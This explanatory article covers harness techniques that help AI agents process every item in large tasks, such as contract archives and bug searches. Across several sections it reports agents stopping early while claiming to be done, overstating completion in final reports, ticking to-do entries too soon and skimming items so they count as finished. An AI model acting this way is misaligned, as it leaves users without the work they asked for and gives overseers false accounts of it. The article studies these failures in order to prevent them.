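# Getting AI agents to cover every item in a large task: task lists, subagents, batches and checkpoints

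## What complete coverage requires and where items get lost

An exhaustive task requires work on every item in a collection, such as every file in a code repository, record in a database, or contract in an archive. People now give such tasks to AI agents, which use a language model to work step by step, opening files and running searches on their own. The agents often process only part of the collection but report that all of it is done. Developers have responded by adding structures around the model, such as fixed item lists, batches, separate agents for different parts of the work, code that loops through the items, and saved progress. These structures prevent some omissions, but each can also cause new ones.

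*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) defines exhaustive search as retrieving every document in a collection that satisfies a given condition. Its examples are a physician who wants all the drugs linked to a particular adverse reaction and a paralegal who wants every court opinion that refers to certain cases. Most searches are not exhaustive. Someone looking for a country's tax rate, for example, needs only one reliable page. People did exhaustive searches long before AI agents existed. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) lists legal disclosure, evidence-based medicine and the search for earlier patents that might invalidate a new application. According to *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015), the organisers of a 2015 research competition, the Total Recall Track, asked for methods that came as close as practicable to finding every relevant document.

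In practice, it is hard for an agent to know when to stop. An agent looking up a tax rate can stop once it finds the correct one, but an agent listing every contract can't tell from the 38 it has listed correctly that another 12 exist.

Suppose a company has 1,000 supplier contracts and needs to find the ones with a change-of-control clause, which gives one party rights, often a right to terminate, if the other party gets a new owner. Fifty of the contracts have one. These numbers are made up, but the proportion is realistic. In the ten collections that Zhang and colleagues assembled, 3.7% to 8.4% of the documents were targets.

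### Agents, context windows and subagents

A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. It can request a file, but other software has to open it and return the contents. That software, called the harness, also supplies the model's instructions and tools and runs the loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, and notes that frameworks use the same words differently.

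A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes the window as a session's working memory, which holds the conversation, file contents and command output. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. If each contract is 10,000 tokens long, the 1,000 contracts total 10 million tokens, while the models that Zhang and colleagues tested can hold about 0.7 million. No single window can hold the archive, so the agent must either read it in portions or search for parts of it.

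Reading in portions usually means dividing the job. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary script, splits up the work, gives each part to a subagent and collects the results. A subagent is an agent with its own context window. Handing parts to many subagents at once is called a fan-out. In programming terms, a map step runs the same operation on each item separately, and a reduce step then combines the results. For the contracts, the map step checks each document for the clause, and the reduce step combines the 1,000 answers into one list.

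### Stopping at 35 of 50

*A harness for every task*, by Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria (Anthropic, June 2026), describes three failures that become more likely the longer Claude works on a complex task in one context window. "Agentic laziness" is when the agent stops partway through a task with many parts and declares it finished, for example after addressing 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Self-preferential bias is a tendency to favour its own findings when asked to check them. Goal drift is a gradual loss of the original objective over many turns, especially after compaction, because every summary leaves something out.

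An agent that stops early leaves contracts unopened, and one that favours its own work is a poor judge of whether it missed any. Goal drift is harder to see. If the user asked the agent to include amendments and a summary written after contract 400 left that instruction out, the agent would keep opening files and returning answers, but to a slightly different question.

Shihipar and Bidasaria propose giving the work to separate subagents, each with its own context window and a narrow, isolated goal. A subagent with ten contracts has a short job to finish and little earlier conversation to summarise. The 35 of 50 figure is an example, not a measurement, and the blog post contains no experiment comparing subagents with a single agent.

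Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so the company's engineers added context resets to the harness. But a lack of room can't be the only cause of early stopping. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used only file collections small enough to fit in the context window of every model they tested, and agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The researchers suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. The problem is also not limited to one company's older models, since the sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* instruct the model not to end its turn while the task is incomplete and to account for every part of the request.

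### Coverage, recall and the truth of the report

"Did the agent do all of it?" can be a question about coverage, recall or the accuracy of the agent's final report. Coverage is the share of items the agent read or processed. Recall is the share of the true answers it found. The report is accurate if the agent did the work it claims to have done. For example, an agent might have to find 50 clauses in 1,000 contracts. If it reads 500 contracts and says so, its coverage is 50% and its report is accurate. If it reads all 1,000 but misses 20 of the clauses, its coverage is 100% and its recall is 60%.

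Smyth and colleagues measured these things separately. They planted defects in collections of files, asked agents to review them, and checked from the tool records which files and lines had reached the model. Runs that touched every file still missed 32% of the planted defects. Runs in which the agent admitted that its review was incomplete missed 77%, more than any other group, but a user who read that admission would at least know to keep looking. The researchers call it an overclaim when an agent says it has finished but its own record contradicts this. In some harnesses, agents more often fail to mention that a search was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that in 184 of 200 Codex runs, the agent never acknowledged in its final message that the search was not exhaustive.

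Recall can also be higher than coverage, because for some questions a well-chosen rule finds many answers that the model never reads. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to find contradictions among 290,956 short documents. It wrote filtering rules, ran them as code over the whole collection, and returned 2,057 correct answers, 1,523 of which had never appeared in the model's context. It still missed most of the contradictions.

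Of the three, recall is the hardest to establish. Coverage can be counted if someone kept a list of the items and a record of what the agent opened. Computing recall requires knowing how many true answers there are, which is usually what the user wanted to find out. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, an article about document searches in lawsuits, argue that recall in a real search can only be estimated, typically with large margins of error. They add that experts disagree about what counts as relevant. If one expert assesses a whole collection and a second expert's independent judgements serve as the answer key, the first will score about 65% on recall and about 65% on precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. It is easier to agree on whether a contract has a change-of-control clause than on whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, but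 some clauses have borderline wording.

### Where a contract can disappear

Between the archive and the user's screen, a contract with the clause can drop out at seven points.

The first place items get lost is the list itself. If a contract is missing from the list, no agent will read it, and comparing the results with the list afterwards will not reveal the gap. A common cause is a source that returns its records in pages, because an agent may mistake the first page for the whole set. *PORA* (2026), a paper on when extra reasoning helps agents, therefore includes the rule that an agent should inspect the paging controls and read to the end whenever a task covers "all" or "every" item.

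A contract on the list may never reach a subagent. On two collections, Zhang and colleagues observed Claude Opus 5.5 screening the documents by keyword and sending its subagents only the excerpts that matched. A keyword screen can miss a contract that provides for "a transfer of the majority of shares" but never uses the phrase "change of control", and then no subagent reads it.

Other contracts are sent to a subagent but no result comes back, because the subagent crashed or a connection failed. Code can hide these failures. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a sample script that lists the files in a folder, runs one subagent to audit each file and returns the audits. A subagent that hits an unrecoverable error leaves an empty entry in the results, and the script's last line removes the empty entries. The documentation explains this, but a user who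 sees only the output gets a shorter list with no sign that audits are missing.

A result that an agent produces without properly reading the item is worse for anyone checking the work, because the item then counts as done. In *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In*, the engineer Hadfield (2025) describes asking Claude Code to audit the security of each of 25 software modules. The first few audits were solid, later ones looked like guesses, and after 18 modules the agent announced that it would combine the rest into a single audit. Hadfield thinks the agent was trying both to finish the list and to audit the code, and gave up depth to reach the end. In 17.8% of the runs where Smyth and colleagues' agents touched every file, the agents read less than half of the lines.

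Shallow reading can also be deliberate and documented. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit of 56,198 web pages in which every page ended with a recorded state. Only 32.4% were in the state for in-depth review, and the rest had gone through a lower-priority triage. The paper states that a closed backlog does not mean equal depth, a difference that a count of finished pages would not have shown.

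A model can also read a clause and fail to recognise it. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. Zhang and colleagues found that the model returned a target document 91% of the time if it had been shown at least half of the text. Both figures count items the agent recognised but later left out as misses, so recognition alone may be somewhat better. Getting the text into the model's context matters far more than how well the model recognises what it reads.

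A clause that a subagent has recognised can still be lost when the orchestrator merges the results. The orchestrator may mistake two contracts with the same supplier for duplicates and keep only one. It may also drop items that score below a threshold. In a search for medical papers, Opus 5.5 had its subagents rate how likely each paper was to be an answer, and kept those above a cutoff it chose. Of the 232 answers it missed, 196 had passed the keyword screen but were rated below the cutoff. The subagents probably failed to recognise some of these as answers and rated others only just too low, so a lower cutoff would have kept them.

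The last place items get lost is the agent's final answer. The merged data may hold 38 contracts while the agent's summary names only the 30 it considers important. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 includes a prompt asking for a self-contained final answer, because the user no longer sees the earlier progress messages once the answer appears. Most readers will miss a contract mentioned only in one of those messages.

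### How small losses multiply

In the illustrative job, 970 of the 1,000 contracts get onto the list. Results come back for 941 of these, and the other 29 either never went out or never returned. The subagents read 900 of the 941 to the end. They recognise 90% of the clauses they read, and 95% of the recognised clauses survive merging. We assume that the 50 contracts with the clause are spread evenly, so each loss of contracts takes a proportionate share of them, and that the final report contains everything left after merging.

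| Stage | Contracts left | Share kept at this stage | Clauses left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the archive | 1,000 | | 50 |
| Listed | 970 | 97% | 48.5 |
| Result returned | 941 | 97% | 47.1 |
| Read through | 900 | 96% | 45 |
| Clause recognised | | 90% | 40.5 |
| Survived merging | | 95% | 38.5 |

Coverage is 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. Recall is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.77, or about 38 of the 50 clauses. Each stage lost at most a tenth, but together they lost nearly a quarter of the clauses.

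Grossman and Cormack made the same calculation for lawsuits. If a keyword filter keeps 70% of the relevant documents, a software classifier finds 80% of those and human reviewers identify 75% of what remains, the whole process finds 42%, well below the 70% of its weakest stage. They complained that vendors quoted the figure for the classifier alone. Agent developers can make the same mistake by testing a model on contracts given to it directly, which measures recognition but not the steps before and after it. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments classified documents very well in samples of 100, but when they had to search collections of thousands, they returned only 63% to 82% of the targets, depending on the model.

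The multiplication also limits how much any single fix can help. A model that recognised every clause it read would raise the total from 38 to about 43, and having the existing model read all 1,000 contracts would also raise it to about 43.

Real losses are seldom spread evenly, so the number of contracts lost is a poor guide to the number of clauses lost. A good keyword screen discards mostly contracts without the clause, so it lowers recall less than the count suggests. Other losses can lower recall more. Suppose the 30 unlisted contracts are old scans in a separate folder, drafted from a template that included the clause more often, and 10 of the 50 are among them. The list is still 97% complete and every later stage performs as before, but the user now gets about 32 of the 50.

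## Listing every item before the work starts

The item list needs its own checks before the work starts, because comparing the results with the list (reconciliation) can't reveal a contract that was never listed. If an archive holds 1,000 contracts but the list includes only 970, the work will look complete once there are 970 results.

### What goes on the list

Building a list starts with deciding what counts as one item. A supplier contract may consist of a signed agreement and two amendments, in three separate files. An amendment can add or delete a change-of-control clause, so a subagent that sees only the agreement may report a clause that no longer applies. For this job, it is better to count an agreement and its amendments as one item. Forty contracts scanned into one PDF present the opposite problem. If the PDF counts as one item, an agent may find a clause on page 3 and record the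 same answer for all forty contracts. Each item should also be small enough for an agent to read in full.

The list should come from a script, which the agent can write, and not from the model's memory of a folder. Harnesses often shorten long tool output before the model receives it. The AppWorld agent in *PORA*, for instance, gets only the first 2,500 characters of each result, or about 60 file names of 40 characters each. An agent that wrote its list from such shortened output would leave out most of a 1,000-contract archive. *PORA* therefore instructs its agent to examine long results inside the program and print only the fields it needs. Saving the list to a file also protects it from compaction.

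Each item then needs a unique identifier that stays the same throughout the job. Row numbers change when someone sorts the spreadsheet, and two items can share a name. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a benchmark of simulated customer service and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the lookup tool returned the added customer first, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. For the contracts, the numbers in the company's own register would work well. If there is no register, the script can assign numbers once and save them.

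A few rows of the finished list might look like this:

| Identifier | Files | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-0001 | Agreement, two amendments | To process | |
| C-0002 | Agreement | Excluded | Exact copy of C-0417 |
| C-0003 | Agreement | Excluded | Customer contract, not a supplier contract |
| C-0004 | Scanned agreement | Waiting | Needs text recognition |

Items the agents will skip stay on the list, each with a reason. If the script silently drops files it can't open, a password-protected contract looks the same as one that never existed. A lawyer can review the exclusions and their reasons in a few minutes and object to a bad rule, such as one that drops every "expired" contract even though some renewed automatically.

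Finally, someone should check the list against a count from a different source, because running the same script twice repeats its mistakes. If the purchasing department's register has 1,000 contract numbers and the list has 970, there are 30 contracts to look for. Comparing the contract numbers themselves is better than comparing only the totals, because a list with 30 contracts missing and 30 duplicates also adds up to 1,000.

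If there is no register, gaps in the contract numbers can help show what is missing. If the archive has contracts 411 and 413, there was probably a 412. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of count on simulated losses from the logs of AI agents. A range meant to contain the true total 95% of the time did so in 94% of trials when every action had a number and records went missing independently, but in only 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the numbering. Contracts signed before the company introduced its numbering would cause the same problem. The highest-numbered contracts also leave no gap if they are lost.

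An empty result needs checking too. *Semantic Network Management* (2026) tested network-management agents with two models. The weaker model filtered collections by identifiers they did not contain. It got nothing back and, on most tasks about the impact of a fault, concluded that no customer was affected. A script that filters for contracts of type "supplier" will fail in the same way if the database labels them "vendor". Counting all records without a filter would expose the error.

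### Sources that return records in pages

Online systems rarely return a whole collection at once. A request for all contracts might return only the first 50, along with a total, a flag that more exist, or a cursor, which is a code for requesting the next page. The script has to request every page and add its items to a single list.

Even a correct loop can skip a record if the collection changes while it runs. Suppose each page holds 50 contracts and someone deletes the tenth contract after the script has read page 1. The contract in position 51 moves up to position 50, which is on page 1. The script continues with page 2 and never reads that contract. Either an export taken at a single moment or a cursor that continues from the last record read, instead of from a position, avoids this.

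*PORA* includes a rule called "coverage closure", which requires the agent to read every page. The rule is for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated shopping, music, email and messaging apps. It applies even when a task needs only the "top" item, since the most-played song may be on the last page. The agent must track which pages it has read and keep the candidates from all of them in one running list, so that page 2 never replaces page 1. If a collection has exactly five items, the agent must request the first page again with a limit of 20, because five may be only the default page size. When a task depends on replies from several people, the agent must page through each person's messages separately and can't substitute one person's reply for another's.

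The warning about five items applies well beyond AppWorld. A list of exactly 50 or 100 contracts may also be incomplete, and if the second request returns exactly 20 items, there may be still more. In the prompt, a short page also counts as proof that the agent has reached the end of a message thread. This isn't safe with services that filter records after dividing them into pages, because full pages can follow a short one. With those services, the script should stop only when there is no further cursor.

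The coverage rules are sensible, but they are supported only by reasoning. The paper reports no run of PORA without them, so their separate effect has not been measured. The complete system finished 129 of 417 AppWorld tasks, compared with 114 for the best competing method. That difference could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 7.7 percentage points. It could also come from PORA's many other instructions or from its trained component, which decides how long the model should reason at each step.

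Agents may not ask for a second page of results unless told to. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to project trackers and similar services. Some responses were too long to deliver whole (37% of requests for one type of project record returned more than 8,000 tokens), but the agents never requested the next portion. The logs come from a single deployment, and the researchers could not confirm the result elsewhere. The agents may also have often had no reason to continue, since many coding tasks need only one file or ticket.

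The newest models do look further if the search result shows that there is more. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to take an irreversible action on a record, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when two records matched the description. They varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent went ahead. The table gives the range for three models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

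| What the search returned | Runs in which the agent acted |
|---|---|
| First match only | 93–100% |
| First match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 38–81% |
| First match, with a note that others may exist | 3–14% |
| First match, a total of 2 and a flag for more | 0% |

When the result included the total and the flag, all three models opened the second record in every run. Most of the 36 earlier models tested opened it in fewer than half. But no model can follow up on a record if nothing in the result indicates that it exists, and many tools leave that information out. In the same paper, a survey of 418 lookup tools found that 85 of the general-purpose tools that cap their results (40%) return no count, flag, cursor or notice. For 73 of the 85, the underlying service supplies at least one of these and the tool discards it. For example, a tool for the payment company Stripe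 drops the field that indicates whether more customers exist. A language model classified the tools, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the classifications and found 18 correct.

This is another reason to build the list with a script that calls the underlying service directly. If the agent has to use a tool, its developer can first test the tool on a collection of known size.

### When nobody knows how many items there are

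When the task is to find the bugs in a program, a script can list the places to look in advance, such as every source file, but not the bugs themselves. The contract job likewise has a known list of contracts and an unknown number of clauses.

For work of unknown size, Anthropic recommends a "loop until done" pattern, in which the orchestrator keeps starting agents until a round produces no new findings. This is better than a fixed number of rounds, which may be too few for one program and wasteful for another. However, the loop can stop too early if the agents in a round miss the remaining items because they didn't search hard enough.

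Suppose ten bugs remain and each round has a 10% chance of finding any given one. The chance that a round finds none of them is 0.9^10, or 35%. Requiring two empty rounds in a row lowers this to 12%. The extra round takes little work, but these figures assume that every bug has some chance of turning up.

Models also tend to stop reporting after the first few findings. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested this with files containing one, three, five or nine security flaws. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 70% to 15%. Nearly everything the two models reported was correct, so their errors were mostly missed flaws. These are older open models, and newer ones may miss fewer, but a short list of findings from one pass is weak evidence that a file has few flaws.

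Repeating an identical search may not find the items it missed the first time. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. The researchers work for Snyk, a security company, and used its own code scanner's findings as the reference. If a configuration found a reference flaw at all, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting performed identically in all five runs, missing every path-traversal flaw, a type of bug that gives attackers access to files outside the intended folder. A loop that compared only the reference flaws would have found nothing new in the second round and stopped.

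Findings outside the reference set caused the opposite problem. Of 161 such findings, 80 appeared in only one run out of five, so a loop could keep reporting "new" findings for a long time. Some may be false alarms, so an agent or a person should verify each one before counting it as new. Agreement between runs doesn't settle whether a finding is real. In one application, all 25 runs reported a database vulnerability in code that never contacted a database, while in another, all 25 reported one that the scanner had missed and that was probably real.

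It makes more sense to change the search each round, for example by using a different model, going through the files in another order, looking for one type of flaw at a time, or running a conventional code scanner.

### Estimating what two passes both missed

The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how many items are still unfound. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and check what share of a second catch has marks.

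Suppose pass A finds 40 bugs and pass B, working separately, finds 35, of which 28 are also among A's 40. Together they have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different bugs. Pass B found 28 of the 40 bugs that A had found, or 70%. If B is equally good at finding the bugs that A missed, it found 70% of all bugs, and since it found 35, the total must be 35 / 0.7 = 50. In general, if A finds *a* items, B finds *b*, and *m* are in both, then B's success rate is *m*/*a* and the estimated total is

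*N* = *b* ÷ (*m*/*a*) = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Here that is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50, so about three bugs are still missing. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers, gives 49.9, with a 95% interval that reaches about 54. So even if the method's assumptions hold, anywhere from zero to seven bugs could remain.

The main assumption is independence, meaning that whether A finds a bug has no bearing on whether B finds it. Two runs of the same model violate this, because a bug that is hard to find in one run is usually hard to find in the other. Suppose a program has 70 bugs, and each pass finds 90% of the 40 easy ones and 10% of the 30 hard ones.

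| | Bugs | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 36 | 36 | 32.4 |
| Hard | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 70 | 39 | 39 | 32.7 |

The estimate is 39 × 39 / 32.7, or about 47. The two passes have found about 45 different bugs, so the search looks almost complete, but 25 bugs are still missing. Giving each run a fresh context window doesn't fix this, since the passes in the example already share no information. Bugs that the model can never find don't affect the estimate. The result from two runs of one model is best treated as a minimum.

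The estimate can also be too high. If the orchestrator gives pass B a list of A's findings and asks for others, as a loop looking for new findings often does, the overlap shrinks toward zero and the estimated total grows without limit. False alarms that appear in only one pass also raise the estimate, as does counting two differently worded reports of the same bug as separate bugs. Merging two different bugs into one makes the estimate too low.

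Theodoro tested the method on AI agents' actions, using several incomplete logs in place of search passes. In the main experiment, the software that forwarded two of the logs crashed and restarted, so both lost records from the same periods. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, raised this to 269, or 269 of 300 if another 23 planned runs that failed integrity checks are counted as failures. In simulations, the estimate also failed when losses were somewhat heavier for actions that one of the records couldn't show. The interval stayed about as narrow, so a user would have had no warning.

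For bug searches, this suggests pairing a model with a code scanner rather than with another run of the same model. Snyk's scanner and the models that Tal and colleagues tested missed different things, which makes the overlap between their findings more informative, although both will find obvious bugs more easily than obscure ones.

Researchers have used related estimates with language models in several ways. According to Theodoro, one project estimated how complete a model's security audit was by treating each angle of the audit as a separate catch. Another counted labelling errors with several models as judges, and its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model knows from repeated queries. The idea is that if many items have come up only once or twice, many others probably haven't come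 up yet. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a formula by Chao based on the same idea. If *S* different items have appeared, *f*₁ of them exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is at least

*S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)).

The paper states that the result covers only what its own sampling process could still find, not what some other process might.

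An agent that knows about capture-recapture may still not use it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent instructed to use this method to estimate the number of unique documents in several overlapping sources. The agent named capture-recapture in its work but scaled up from a small sample instead. It had already downloaded content fingerprints that would have shown which documents the sources shared, but it never used them. A corrected run came closer to the true number but still overshot it. The arithmetic takes one line of code, so the orchestrating script can do it from the two saved lists of findings.

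## To-do lists that the agent keeps for itself

A script can write the item list before an agent starts work. Many harnesses also let the agent write and update its own to-do list of the steps it plans to take. For the contracts job, the item list has 1,000 rows, while the to-do list might have five entries, such as "search the archive" and "write the summary".

### How the list works

The harness gives the model a tool for writing the list. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 3)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes the tool in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications. According to the tool's description, the model should use it for tasks with three or more distinct steps. If a user asks the model to add a dark mode toggle to a settings page and run the tests, the model first calls the tool with a list of entries, each with an identifier, a short text and a status. The harness stores the list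 and can display it to the user.

An entry starts as pending, changes to in progress when the agent begins the step, and ends as completed. Usually only one entry may be in progress. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) enforces this in code, so starting a second entry returns the first to pending. OpenAI relied on instructions instead. In its Codex prompt for GPT-5.1 (from the code change *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*), it told the model never to move an entry straight from pending to completed, but let it mark every step completed if a single pass of work had finished them all.

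The list helps partly because of where it sits in the context window. The user's request is at the start of the conversation, and hundreds of tool calls may separate it from the model's next decision. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context. Each time the agent rewrites its list, it puts a new copy of the plan at the end of the conversation, where the model is more likely to use it.

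Some harnesses repeat the plan without waiting for the agent to do so. Fan, Zhang and colleagues built one for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) that stores the plan outside the conversation and adds the current version to the model's input before every turn. According to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), Codex also refers to the plan in the prompts it uses to compact the conversation into a summary, so a record of finished steps can survive. Spring AI relies on the application's chat memory to keep the list, so if that memory drops the list, it is no longer in the model's input.

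### Which tools are current

| Tool | How the agent changes the list | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: TodoWrite | Sends the whole list again | Optional replacement for the Task tools |
| Claude Code: TaskCreate, TaskUpdate, TaskGet, TaskList | Adds or changes one entry at a time | On by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models |
| Codex: update_plan | Calls the tool again with the updated plan | Off by default since 31 August 2026 |
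| Spring AI: TodoWriteTool | Sends a list of entries | Developers add it themselves |
| LangChain deep agents: write_todos | Writes the list again | Included |

Claude Code's newer TaskUpdate tool changes a single entry, so an update no longer puts the whole plan back into recent context. The agent has to call TaskList to do that.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from offering these tools by default. Anthropic says, without giving measurements, that its newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. It recommends turning the tools on only for applications that read the calls, for example to display progress. OpenAI changed Codex for a different reason. Developers had connected Codex to project trackers such as Linear and Jira, and the agent would update its own plan, the tracker or both, until the two no longer matched. In automated runs, nobody was looking at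 the plan.

### Forgotten steps, early stops and false ticks

A to-do list is meant to prevent forgotten steps. An agent that has to search contracts, fill in a spreadsheet and draft an email is less likely to forget the email if its list includes it. Tzolov promises "agents that never skip steps", but reports no tests.

An agent can also stop while its list still shows unfinished work. In *Deepagent does not complete all to dos*, LangChain user riccardofresi posted the log of an agent that was supposed to check a program's conversion from one language to another. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4.1, wrote nine to-dos, read some files and ticked the first entry. It then wrote the same list again and stopped, with eight entries pending. Its instructions included, in capitals, an order to complete the plan "whatever it takes". This is one practitioner's report, not an experiment,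 but it shows that an accurate list doesn't keep an agent working if nothing in the harness acts on it.

Newer models can stop early too. In a July 2026 interview, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that users dislike it when Claude Code announces that it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.3-Codex to remove prompts for upfront plans or status updates, because these prompts can make the model stop before the work is complete. This advice applies to messages to the user, not to the plan tool.

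An agent can also make the opposite mistake and tick an entry too soon. The basic tools accept whatever status the agent sends, so "completed" means only that the agent considered the step finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identified 235 claims that overstated a task's success, 110 of which overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch in the main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository. An entry reading "push the changes" would have looked complete even though the pull request hadn't been updated.

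Agents also mark work as less advanced than it is. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents in simulated customer service end each message with a tag for the stage they had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag in 87–89% of messages sent after the task was complete, but in only 6–12% of those sent partway through. Among the five systems that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. After the researchers stripped some formatting from its replies, GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task but right only 48% of the time at the end, when its errors all named an earlier stage. A list that lags behind the work mostly causes repeated work, but an item ticked too early may never get done, especially if another agent later resumes from the list and relies on it.

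### One entry for 950 contracts

Here is a bad to-do list for the contracts job:

- Find the contract archive (completed)
- Review the first 50 contracts (completed)
- Review the remaining contracts (in progress)
- Write the summary (pending)

Some products turn such a list into a progress counter. Cloudera's *Agent task management* describes one that reads "2/5 done". For the list above, the counter would read "2/4 done" when the agent had read only 5% of the contracts. The third entry covers 950 contracts, and if the agent ticks it after reading 300, the list won't show that the other 650 are unread.

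These tools encourage short lists, which are enough for fixing a bug. Codex's first planning instructions, in *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, called for a short list of one-sentence steps, and *plan.rs* in the open-source agent VT Code sets a maximum of 12 steps.

Giving each contract its own to-do entry isn't a good solution either. If an entry takes 15 tokens, a list of 1,000 takes 15,000. An agent that rewrote the list after every contract would generate 15 million tokens, more than the 10 million in the contracts themselves. Updating single entries avoids the rewriting but still takes thousands of tool calls.

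It is better to keep the contracts in the item list and use the to-do list for stages of work, with a condition for finishing each one:

| Entry | Finished when |
|---|---|
| Build the item list | Its contract numbers match the purchasing register |
| Process C-0001 to C-0050 | The results file has one valid record for each number |
| Process C-0051 to C-0100 | Same condition |
| (18 more entries of 50 contracts) | Same condition |
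| Compare results with the item list | No number is missing or duplicated |
| Write the report | It names every contract whose record contains a clause |

A script can check most of these conditions without asking the agent. If the agent ticks off an entry it hasn't finished, it also misses at most 50 contracts, and the entry gives their numbers.

### What happens without the list

Few experiments have removed a to-do tool and left the rest of the harness unchanged. Fan and colleagues ran the clearest one, testing four models on the 500 software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. They turned off the plan tool along with its instructions, its reminders and the copy of the plan added before each turn.

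| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The plan significantly raised only the weakest model's success rate. With the plan, the share of that model's runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 68.6% to 27.8%, and its median run lengthened from 5 turns to 40. The two strongest models solved about as many bugs either way but cost around 30% less with the plan, mainly because they did less checking after their edits. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the weakest model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 13.5% with the plan and the other models' rates did not rise, but none of these differences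 was significant.

These results fit Anthropic's decision to drop the tools for its newer models. But both benchmarks measure whether an agent reaches a particular result, such as a fixed bug, not how much of a large collection it reads. Skipping checks does little harm when a test suite will catch mistakes. In a contract search, the skipped checks might have revealed files the agent hadn't read.

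The content of a plan matters as well. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents in a simulated shop either a plan written for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The real plans raised success by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), mostly on the more complex tasks. The researchers supplied the plans in advance, so the result doesn't show that agents write equally useful ones for themselves.

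Removing parts of a harness can improve its results. In *SHarP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 24 of 27 removable parts out of OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, and success on a set of question-answering tasks rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. With all 27 removed, it fell to 14.4%. These figures don't show the effect of any single part, because many were removed at once, but they are a reason to test a to-do tool on the job at hand before relying on it.

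### Entries that start as failing

A stronger kind of list gives every entry a test and marks the entry as failing until the agent passes the test. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes a project to build a copy of the claude.ai website. One agent expanded the user's request into a file of more than 200 features. The entry for the "new chat" button lists five steps, including clicking the button and verifying that a new conversation appears, and ends with `"passes": false`. Later agents worked through the features one at a time.

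The file outlasts any single context window, and any feature the agent hasn't reached stays marked as failing. According to a summary by ZenML, Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, for the file because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries in it than in a plain text list.

A contract's entry could start out like this:

`{"contract": "C-0412", "read_to_end": false, "clause_found": null, "quote": null}`

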